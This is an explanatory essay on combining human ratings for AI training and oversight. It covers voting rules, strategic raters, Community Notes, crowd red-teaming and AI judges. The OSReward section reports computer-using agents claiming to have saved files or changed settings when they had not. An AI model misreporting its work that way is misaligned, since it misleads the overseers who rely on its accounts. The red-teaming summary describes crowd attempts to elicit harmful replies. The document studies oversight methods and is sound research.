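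| Low-income students | 20% | 9 | 2 |
| Average | | 8.2 | 7.6 |

Mentioning the grant gives higher average satisfaction but loses 80% of comparisons. The pooled fit therefore scores leaving it out higher by ln 4, about 1.39. The labels don't show that one group would lose one point and the other would lose seven.

Weighting each rater equally doesn't help here, because the high-income students really are the majority. Fitting the same comparisons in a cleverer way doesn't help either. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that with just two raters and two answers, any method can end up arbitrarily far from the average of the raters' true scores, even with unlimited labels. To recover the average, a developer has to collect information about how strong people's preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues note the danger that a model could then cater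 to whoever feels most strongly.

Their own remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion each label reflected. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. The drop correctly indicated that the input lacked relevant information, in this case the criterion each rater had used.

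Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range, at the 1st percentile, penalizes answers that some raters would strongly reject. On prompts written to trick a model into a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. The best version of the new method, using this cautious scoring, did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Without the cautious scoring, the same version ranked the harmful reply higher 32% of the time.

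These are real labels, and the improvement is large. But the conflict came from two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't show that the method would protect a minority when all raters have the same instructions.

### How a duplicate answer can change the winner

Suppose someone asks what to do about a noisy neighbour, and 100 raters compare every pair of three answers. The first suggests a polite letter, the second a talk, and the third a complaint to the landlord. The project then adds a fourth answer that slightly rewords the third. Raters treat these two answers alike and split evenly between them.

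| Answer | Wins against the letter | Wins against the talk | Wins against a complaint | Average with one complaint | Average with two complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | – | 60% | 75% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| Talk | 40% | – | 90% | 65.0% | 73.3% |
| Complaint | 25% | 10% | – | 17.5% | 28.3% |

When the answers include one complaint, the pooled fit scores the letter highest. When they include two, it scores the talk highest, although the raters' preferences haven't changed. The talk gains because it beats complaints by a wider margin than the letter does, and there are now twice as many complaints. The Copeland rule picks the letter both times because a majority prefers it to each of the other answers.

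A company that collects comparisons may influence the result just by leaving paraphrases in the set of answers. This could easily happen because language models often produce several versions of the same answer.

Procaccia and colleagues solve this by weighting answers instead of raters. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. In the example, the two complaints would each get about half the weight of a single complaint, and the letter would lead again by 67.5% to 65%. They prove that under this rule, adding a near-copy barely changes anyone's scores, as long as raters also judge the copies nearly the same.

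The developer must still choose how to measure closeness. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" can score as almost identical on a crude measure even though they mean opposite things. In a case study by Procaccia and colleagues, the standard fit was much more sensitive to copies than the weighted one. The study used a single prompt and language models as the raters, so nobody yet knows how much the method would help with human labels.

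### Protecting the worst-off group, or training several models

A developer may not want to maximize an average at all. Under a max-min objective, one form of what researchers call group-robust training, it looks for the model whose least satisfied group is as satisfied as possible:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r_g(y)].$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's way of answering, $y$ is an answer it gives, and $r_g$ is the score group $g$ would give that answer. In the grant example, the least satisfied group gives the answer an 8 if it mentions the grant and a 2 if it doesn't, so under max-min the model mentions the grant.

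The max-min rule can leave everyone outside the worst-off group much less satisfied. Suppose one answer has a satisfaction score of 9 for 99% of people and 2 for the remaining 1%, while another scores 3 for everyone. Max-min selects the second, which cuts average satisfaction from 8.93 to 3. The rule also gives a lot of power to whoever defines the groups, and to any small group whose low scores come from carelessness.

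A milder option is to maximize the product of people's scores, which economists call Nash welfare. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both answers average 2, but the one everyone finds acceptable has the higher product, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

These objectives need more information than one comparison per rater can give. An even split between answers A and B could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the population loves A and hates B while the other half feels the reverse. Repeating the question, as in the self-consistency check, would help distinguish these cases, because only people with strong preferences would reliably repeat their choice. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out a population's mix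 of tastes. The developer must record which labels came from the same person, and should not take Barreto and colleagues' result to its extreme by collecting every label from a different rater.

A developer can also train several models when raters disagree, instead of fitting one model to everyone. It can group raters by background or past choices and train a reward model for each group. Or it can train a small set of models weighted to match the observed split, so that if 60% of people prefer A, models with 60% of the weight prefer A too. The product might then show several answers, let users pick a model, or choose one at random.

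Training a separate model for each group of raters leaves fewer labels per model. If 13,500 labels are split equally among ten groups, each model learns from 1,350. Fitting a model to each user could also reinforce the views that person already has. Conitzer and colleagues add that some decisions need a single system, such as one that a national government uses for all its citizens.

For adapting to individuals, Raj's evidence came from real ratings and Barreto and colleagues' from simulated people.

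### Should developers choose a voting rule?

Conitzer and colleagues, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argue that developers should treat combining raters' labels as a problem in social choice, the study of how groups reach collective decisions. They claim that people often disagree about answers because they have different values, so there is no single true score for the fit to estimate. Turning their labels into one ranking is then a collective decision, and the formula that does it is in effect a voting rule, which researchers can test against exact conditions. If the standard fit fails reasonable conditions that another rule meets, developers have a reason to consider switching.

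The claim about values is true of only some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues would add that some labels express no preference, and that a better voting rule can't fix those labels. The Borda result strongly supports the claim that the fit acts as a voting rule.

The claim that the fit fails reasonable conditions rests mainly on a proof by Ge and colleagues. They consider two conditions:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers A to B, A must score higher than B.
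- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to express it, the rule must return that ranking.

They prove that the Bradley–Terry fit can violate both when the reward model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, even with every rater's complete ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use a case with only one rater to explain how a fit can overrule a unanimous preference.

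Suppose the only rater values accuracy twice as much as warmth. Answer A is much warmer than B and equally accurate, while C is very slightly more accurate than B and very slightly less warm. The rater ranks them A, C, B. If the fit limits the total size of the two feature weights, nearly all the weight goes to warmth, because warmth best explains A's two wins. C then scores below B, although the rater prefers C. With several raters, disagreement limits the weights in a similar way, since large weights would make the model too confident about choices they disagree on.

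Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail with a more flexible reward model, whether the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a simple neural network. When the score is a weighted sum, Pareto optimality holds under suitable assumptions if the differences between compared answers are equally large and spread evenly across all directions. A developer could try to approximate these conditions by choosing which answers to compare, but majority consistency can fail even then.

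Ge and colleagues instead designed a rule that meets both conditions. Among the answers the reward model can rank first, it gives first place to the one that beats the most other answers by majority vote. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on. When everyone prefers one answer to another, the rule never reverses that order.

All of these results are mathematical, as Ge and colleagues stress about their own, so they show that failures are possible but not how often they happen in real reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that large groups of raters will rarely be unanimous. They think the condition matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as honesty and harmlessness.

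The main objection to this approach is that no voting rule meets every reasonable condition. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved this for rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. If there are at least three options, and such a rule follows unanimous preferences and orders each pair of options based only on how people order that pair, then it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always win.

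Conitzer and colleagues reply that the usual way out is to let the order of A and B depend partly on other options. That leaves many rules to choose from, and they can disagree badly. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options:

| Voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A, B, C | A, C, B | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant run-off eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The majorities also form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A rule called ranked pairs breaks the circle by ignoring the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins.

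Arrow's theorem means that voting theory can't pick a rule without a value judgment. The theorem doesn't justify keeping the standard fit by default, because the standard fit is also a voting rule with known faults. A developer can ask which faults would do the most damage in its own data. For example, sensitivity to copies is a serious fault if the data includes many paraphrased answers.

An aggregation method can also avoid choosing a single winner. Nash learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model to give a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. Halpern and colleagues compare methods by the worst-case ratio of the best possible average satisfaction to the average satisfaction achieved. When raters choose very decisively, this ratio is at least about twice as large for the standard fit as for Nash learning. This result is also a proof about worst cases, so it gives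 little information about typical ones.

### Raters who exaggerate

Under most voting rules, people can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three raters who score an answer from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If all three score honestly, the average is 5. If the third rater reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 they want.

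Raters can do something similar with comparisons. In the neighbour example with one complaint, the letter wins 135 comparisons and the talk 130. At least 15 of the 100 raters must prefer the talk to the letter and the letter to the complaint. If six of them falsely say they prefer the complaint to the letter, the letter drops to 129 wins and the talk ranks first.

A theorem from the 1970s shows that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. Doing this strategically is harder for people who don't know the rule or how others are voting, and most paid raters probably know neither. Volunteers and visitors to a public leaderboard may know more and care more about the result. No one seems to have measured how often raters of any kind misreport strategically.

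Caps and per-rater weights also give raters a reason to open more accounts. Under the cap of 100 labels, each of the ten prolific raters could get back to 900 by using nine accounts. Any per-person remedy therefore relies on checks that each account belongs to a different person.

Taking the median instead of the average removes the incentive to exaggerate a rating. The median of 6, 6 and 3 is 6, and it stays 6 if the third rater says 0. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies this idea to whole reward functions. Its method estimates a separate set of feature weights for each rater, takes the median of each weight across raters, and makes cautious assumptions where the estimates are uncertain. A rater whose weight is already above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. The protection is approximate, because estimates from a limited number of labels contain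 errors and the cautious assumptions leave some room for manipulation.

The method requires enough labels from each rater to estimate that person's weights, which is difficult when each rater gives only a few. It also ignores how strongly people feel. In the grant example, most students slightly prefer to leave the grant out, so the median rater does too, however much low-income students need to know about it. A rule that accounted for that need would include the grant, but would also give every other rater a reason to claim an equally strong need.

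## Distributed people as a check on AI systems

Caps, weights and voting rules help a developer find out what a group of people prefers. The same people can also notice when a system does something wrong. Oversight by distributed reviewers means having many people judge an AI system's behavior to catch its faults, whether or not anyone uses their judgments for training.

One unusual label hardly matters in a preference dataset, which describes typical answers, but it may be the only label that matters in oversight. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 1,000 answers about medicines, and 100 reviewers read 20 different answers each. There is an 86% chance that at least one of those 2,000 answers is dangerous, yet two such answers would lower an average approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. If all 100 reviewers read the same 20 answers, the chance drops to 2%.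 Having several people judge each item is therefore a poor way to search for rare faults, although it works well for measuring disagreement.

Someone then has to check the reports. If the reviewers catch two dangerous answers but also wrongly flag 1% of about 2,000 safe ones, the developer receives about 22 reports, 20 of them false alarms. Only one person read each answer, so the reports can't be sorted by vote, but a pharmacist can check them. A report the pharmacist confirms counts even if the other 99 reviewers saw nothing wrong. A reviewer's share of the labels is therefore a poor measure of their influence, and whoever decides which reports to check may have more influence than any reviewer.

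### Anthropic's crowd red-teaming in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early effort to have a crowd red-team a model, which means trying to make it behave badly. Anthropic had 324 US workers, nearly all from Mechanical Turk, make 38,961 such attempts in conversation with a model. At each turn the model gave two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. Anthropic then used many of these choices to train a reward model.

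About 50 workers made about 80% of the attempts, so the effective number of workers was at most about 78. The researchers reran their analysis to allow for very prolific workers and for unusually skilled ones, and their main results held. Models trained with RLHF still became harder to break as they got larger, while the other three types showed no clear trend. This suggests that the uneven spread of attempts didn't distort the comparison between models, though it doesn't show that the workers found most of the faults.

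Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a particular target, starting with a particular letter. With 20 targets and 26 letters, a worker could make 520 attempts from one template. The number of attempts is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly a crowd has searched. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to obtain harmful computer code, although the models were trained partly on Python code. Their own informal testing also found types of successful attack that were missing from the dataset.

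Workers often disagreed about what counted as a success. Three reviewers reread each of 1,000 conversations. When they only had to say whether the attempt had worked, their agreement was 0.55 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for several judges. It fell to 0.49 when the researchers included the original worker's verdict, and to 0.32 on the full five-point scale. Ganguli and colleagues also doubted that workers could judge some of the answers they obtained, since someone who knows no chemistry can't tell working instructions for making a drug from nonsense that sounds alarming.

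### How Community Notes limits the power of a bloc

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, also uses a crowd to check content. Users write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. The designers built the system to limit the influence of any bloc of like-minded raters. It is the largest crowdsourced fact-checking system, though it checks posts rather than AI systems.

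When it began in 2021, under the name Birdwatch, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", so a large enough faction could push one through alone. In February 2022 the company switched to a method that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, call bridging-based ranking. It uses matrix factorisation, which summarises a huge, mostly empty table of raters and notes with a few numbers for each. The predicted rating of note $n$ by rater $u$, where 1 is helpful and 0 is not, is

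$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and $i_u$ is the rater's own leniency. $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints, which the software infers from past ratings alone. $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain. In the basic version, a note appears if $i_n$ is at least 0.40.

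The software chooses the numbers that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty on $i_n$ is five times the penalty on $f_n$, so when raters from one side praise a note, the fit mostly attributes the praise to their shared viewpoint.

Suppose the software has placed raters at +1 or −1, and that $\mu + i_u$ is 0.2 for all of them.

| Note | Helpful ratings from the +1 side | Helpful ratings from the −1 side | Helpful overall | $i_n$ | Old 84% rule | Bridging rule |
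|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.30 | Hidden | Hidden |
| B | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0.50 | Hidden | Shown |
| C | 80 of 80 | No ratings | 100% | 0.13 | Shown | Hidden |

Fitting note A requires $i_n + f_n = 0.8$ and $i_n - f_n = -0.2$, so $i_n = 0.30$. Fitting note C requires only $i_n + f_n = 0.8$, and the total penalty is smallest when $i_n = 0.13$ and $f_n = 0.67$.

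If the +1 side sent 800 raters to note A instead of 80, 98% of the note's ratings would be helpful and it would pass the old rule. Its $i_n$ would stay at 0.30 as long as the raters' positions didn't change. Bridging stops a majority from forcing a note through, but it does this by giving each side something close to a veto. If all 20 raters on the −1 side rejected note B, its $i_n$ would fall to 0.15 and the note would be hidden.

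The original version also had a quality filter that dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdict less than 66% of the time, along with those who had written poorly rated notes. Together these rules removed about half of the raters. As with other agreement filters, some of those removed may have been careful people who disagreed with the verdict.

### What the notes achieve

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the two rules in a survey of its users. People who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. In a later survey, the reduction with matrix factorisation was about 26%. Each survey used only a few dozen notes, so the exact figures are uncertain.

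How much a community note slows a post's spread depends heavily on when the note appears. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,078 posts from 2023 and compared those that received a note with a weighted mix of similar posts that didn't. A note cut later reposts by 46.1%, but reposts over the post's whole life by only 11.6%. These figures imply that about three quarters of the reposts expected without a note had already happened when the note appeared.

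Not all the estimates agree. According to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), one research group first found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average and later found no effect on engagement. Corrections may not change what the people who receive them post later either, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

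The rule may have changed how raters behave. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes from before and after the switch. Afterwards, raters split less cleanly into two camps, even though the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators scored the later notes higher, but they scored only 160 notes, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The company changed the rule for everyone at once, so other changes on the platform may explain part of the shift.

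### Which notes never appear

Most Community Notes on X never reach the public. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025; later updated with data to June 2026) found that 9.4% of notes written since 2024 had the status "helpful", while 87.1% still needed more ratings. An unpublished note may be wrong, partisan or merely unread, and its status doesn't show which.

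Which people count as "usually disagreeing" also depends on how the software represents disagreement. X's model uses a single line that roughly matches left and right in politics. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that adding a second dimension improved its predictions of ratings not used in the fitting. They interpret this dimension as trust in institutions, though they didn't measure trust directly.

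Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most disagreement on it. Adding the dimension to the model wouldn't by itself lead X to publish more of the latter group, because their $i_n$ stays low with or without it. X would have to decide whether a note should bridge both divides, which would hide more notes, or just one, which would show more.

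The design limits blocs, but participation is still uneven. The most active 1% of raters cast 23.1% of the ratings, and the most active 10% cast 61.5%. Andreou and Sirivianos suggest that this core of raters may shape the map of viewpoints used to interpret everyone else's ratings. Authorship is also concentrated. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that the top 1% of authors have written 36% of the helpful notes since 2024.

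Small languages have a different problem, too few raters. Only 7.76% of notes in Greek script appear, compared with 10.85% of all notes. But the typical Greek note receives 19 ratings, while the typical note overall receives 37. Andreou and Sirivianos found that Greek notes did about as well as others after allowing for the number of ratings. Recruiting Greek-speaking raters would therefore help more than changing the formula. Lowering the threshold for small groups would be risky, since a coordinated bloc needs fewer people to sway the result there.

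The most serious objection for oversight is that a correct warning can fail because one side dislikes it. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research across 13 countries which found that the system leaves too much polarising content without notes around elections. X also gives new contributors a reason to follow the crowd, because they must earn the right to write notes by rating in line with the consensus, as Bertani and colleagues explain. A platform can reasonably require broad agreement before it shows a correction to millions of people, but a developer looking for a dangerous fault should investigate a warning without waiting for that agreement.

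### AI writers and human raters

In September 2025, X began letting AI systems write Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this arrangement a few months earlier, with both people and AI writing notes but only people rating them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They run Community Notes and built its largest AI writer, the Community Writer.

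In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a published note, 42% had no note proposed by a person and 30% had none proposed by an AI, so people and AIs often covered different posts. The number of notes shown each day has risen 86% since AI writers arrived.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI writer between November 2025 and January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning and neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, and right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher. Yet X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected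 fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

These results measure approval rather than accuracy. Medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be correct, which is some evidence that published notes are usually accurate, but that check predates the AI writers. The Community Writer learns from data on which notes people found helpful, and the same crowd's ratings decide whether its notes appear, so training and rating could miss the same faults. X would probably catch dead links, since at least 95% of a new AI writer's notes must have working links, but a plausible misreading of a real source would be harder to catch.

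Human attention is now the scarce resource. A note effectively needs ten ratings to appear, and more than half of the undecided notes have fewer. The Community Writer therefore deletes its own notes when a model predicts they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves raters' time, but it also gives the first few people to see a note more influence over whether anyone else can judge it. People still decide which notes to show, as Miller and colleagues stress, but software increasingly limits which notes they can judge.

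### Judging work beyond one's own skill

A group of ordinary people can judge well when each member has some idea of the answer. Slaughter and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which groups of as few as 15 people identified misinformation as accurately as professional fact-checkers. If 15 reviewers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 95% of the time. But if a convincing error fools most of them, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 21% of the time, and adding more reviewers lowers that further.

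AI agents make many convincing errors. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) studied computer-using agents, which carry out tasks by clicking and typing in ordinary software. An agent may report that it has saved a file or changed a setting when it hasn't. A reviewer has to read a record of up to 100 steps, including screenshots, actions and the agent's stated reasoning, and decide whether the task succeeded.

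Six annotators, all graduate students in computer science, did the first round of labelling. Before they began, they divided up the platforms and tried out the software. Three of them judged each record independently and wrote down their reasons. They marked even a correct answer as a failure if the agent had guessed it instead of finding or checking it in the software.

All three annotators agreed on 75% of the 1,128 records. Two senior reviewers discussed each of the other 282 instead of taking a vote. After discarding 109 records with quality problems, the team had 1,019 verdicts. A further review of 373 difficult candidates found 18 that were wrong. The work took roughly 800 hours of human time, or about 47 minutes per final verdict.

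More annotators would shorten the first round but also send more disputes to the senior reviewers. At the same rate, 100,000 records would produce 25,000 disputes and take about 78,000 hours, or nearly 40 years of full-time work for one person. New annotators would also need to learn the software, and less experienced ones would probably produce more disputes. Expert review expands slowly because a project can recruit hundreds of people to read records much faster than it can find people able to settle their disagreements.

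### Would an AI assistant help?

AI judges are far cheaper than human ones. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models on the same records, and the most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the human verdict 89.7% of the time at a cost of about 10 cents a record. On 284 especially hard records, its agreement was 69.7%. A judge that always answered "fail" would have done about as well, because about 70% of those runs were failures. Newer models may do better.

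In two thirds of their errors, the models judged an unfinished task to be complete. They relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the text of its reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while giving the judge a different selection of screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. A human reviewer who starts from such a judge's summary could easily end up relying too much on the agent's account as well. Sun and colleagues tested the models alone, so their results don't show how people would do with this help. *Bias in the Loop* suggests that taking more time would only partly solve the problem.

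Asking several AI judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of the best three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone. Yet for 99% of the records, at least one model in the pool gave the right verdict.

A project could let AI judges decide the records they agree on and send the rest to people. Sun and colleagues did something similar to build a training set of nearly 100,000 examples, keeping only runs on which almost all the strong judges agreed. For oversight, this approach would save many hours on easy cases, but people would never see a failure that every judge missed. They would also see a higher share of difficult records, the kind that trained annotators disagreed about and senior reviewers had to settle.
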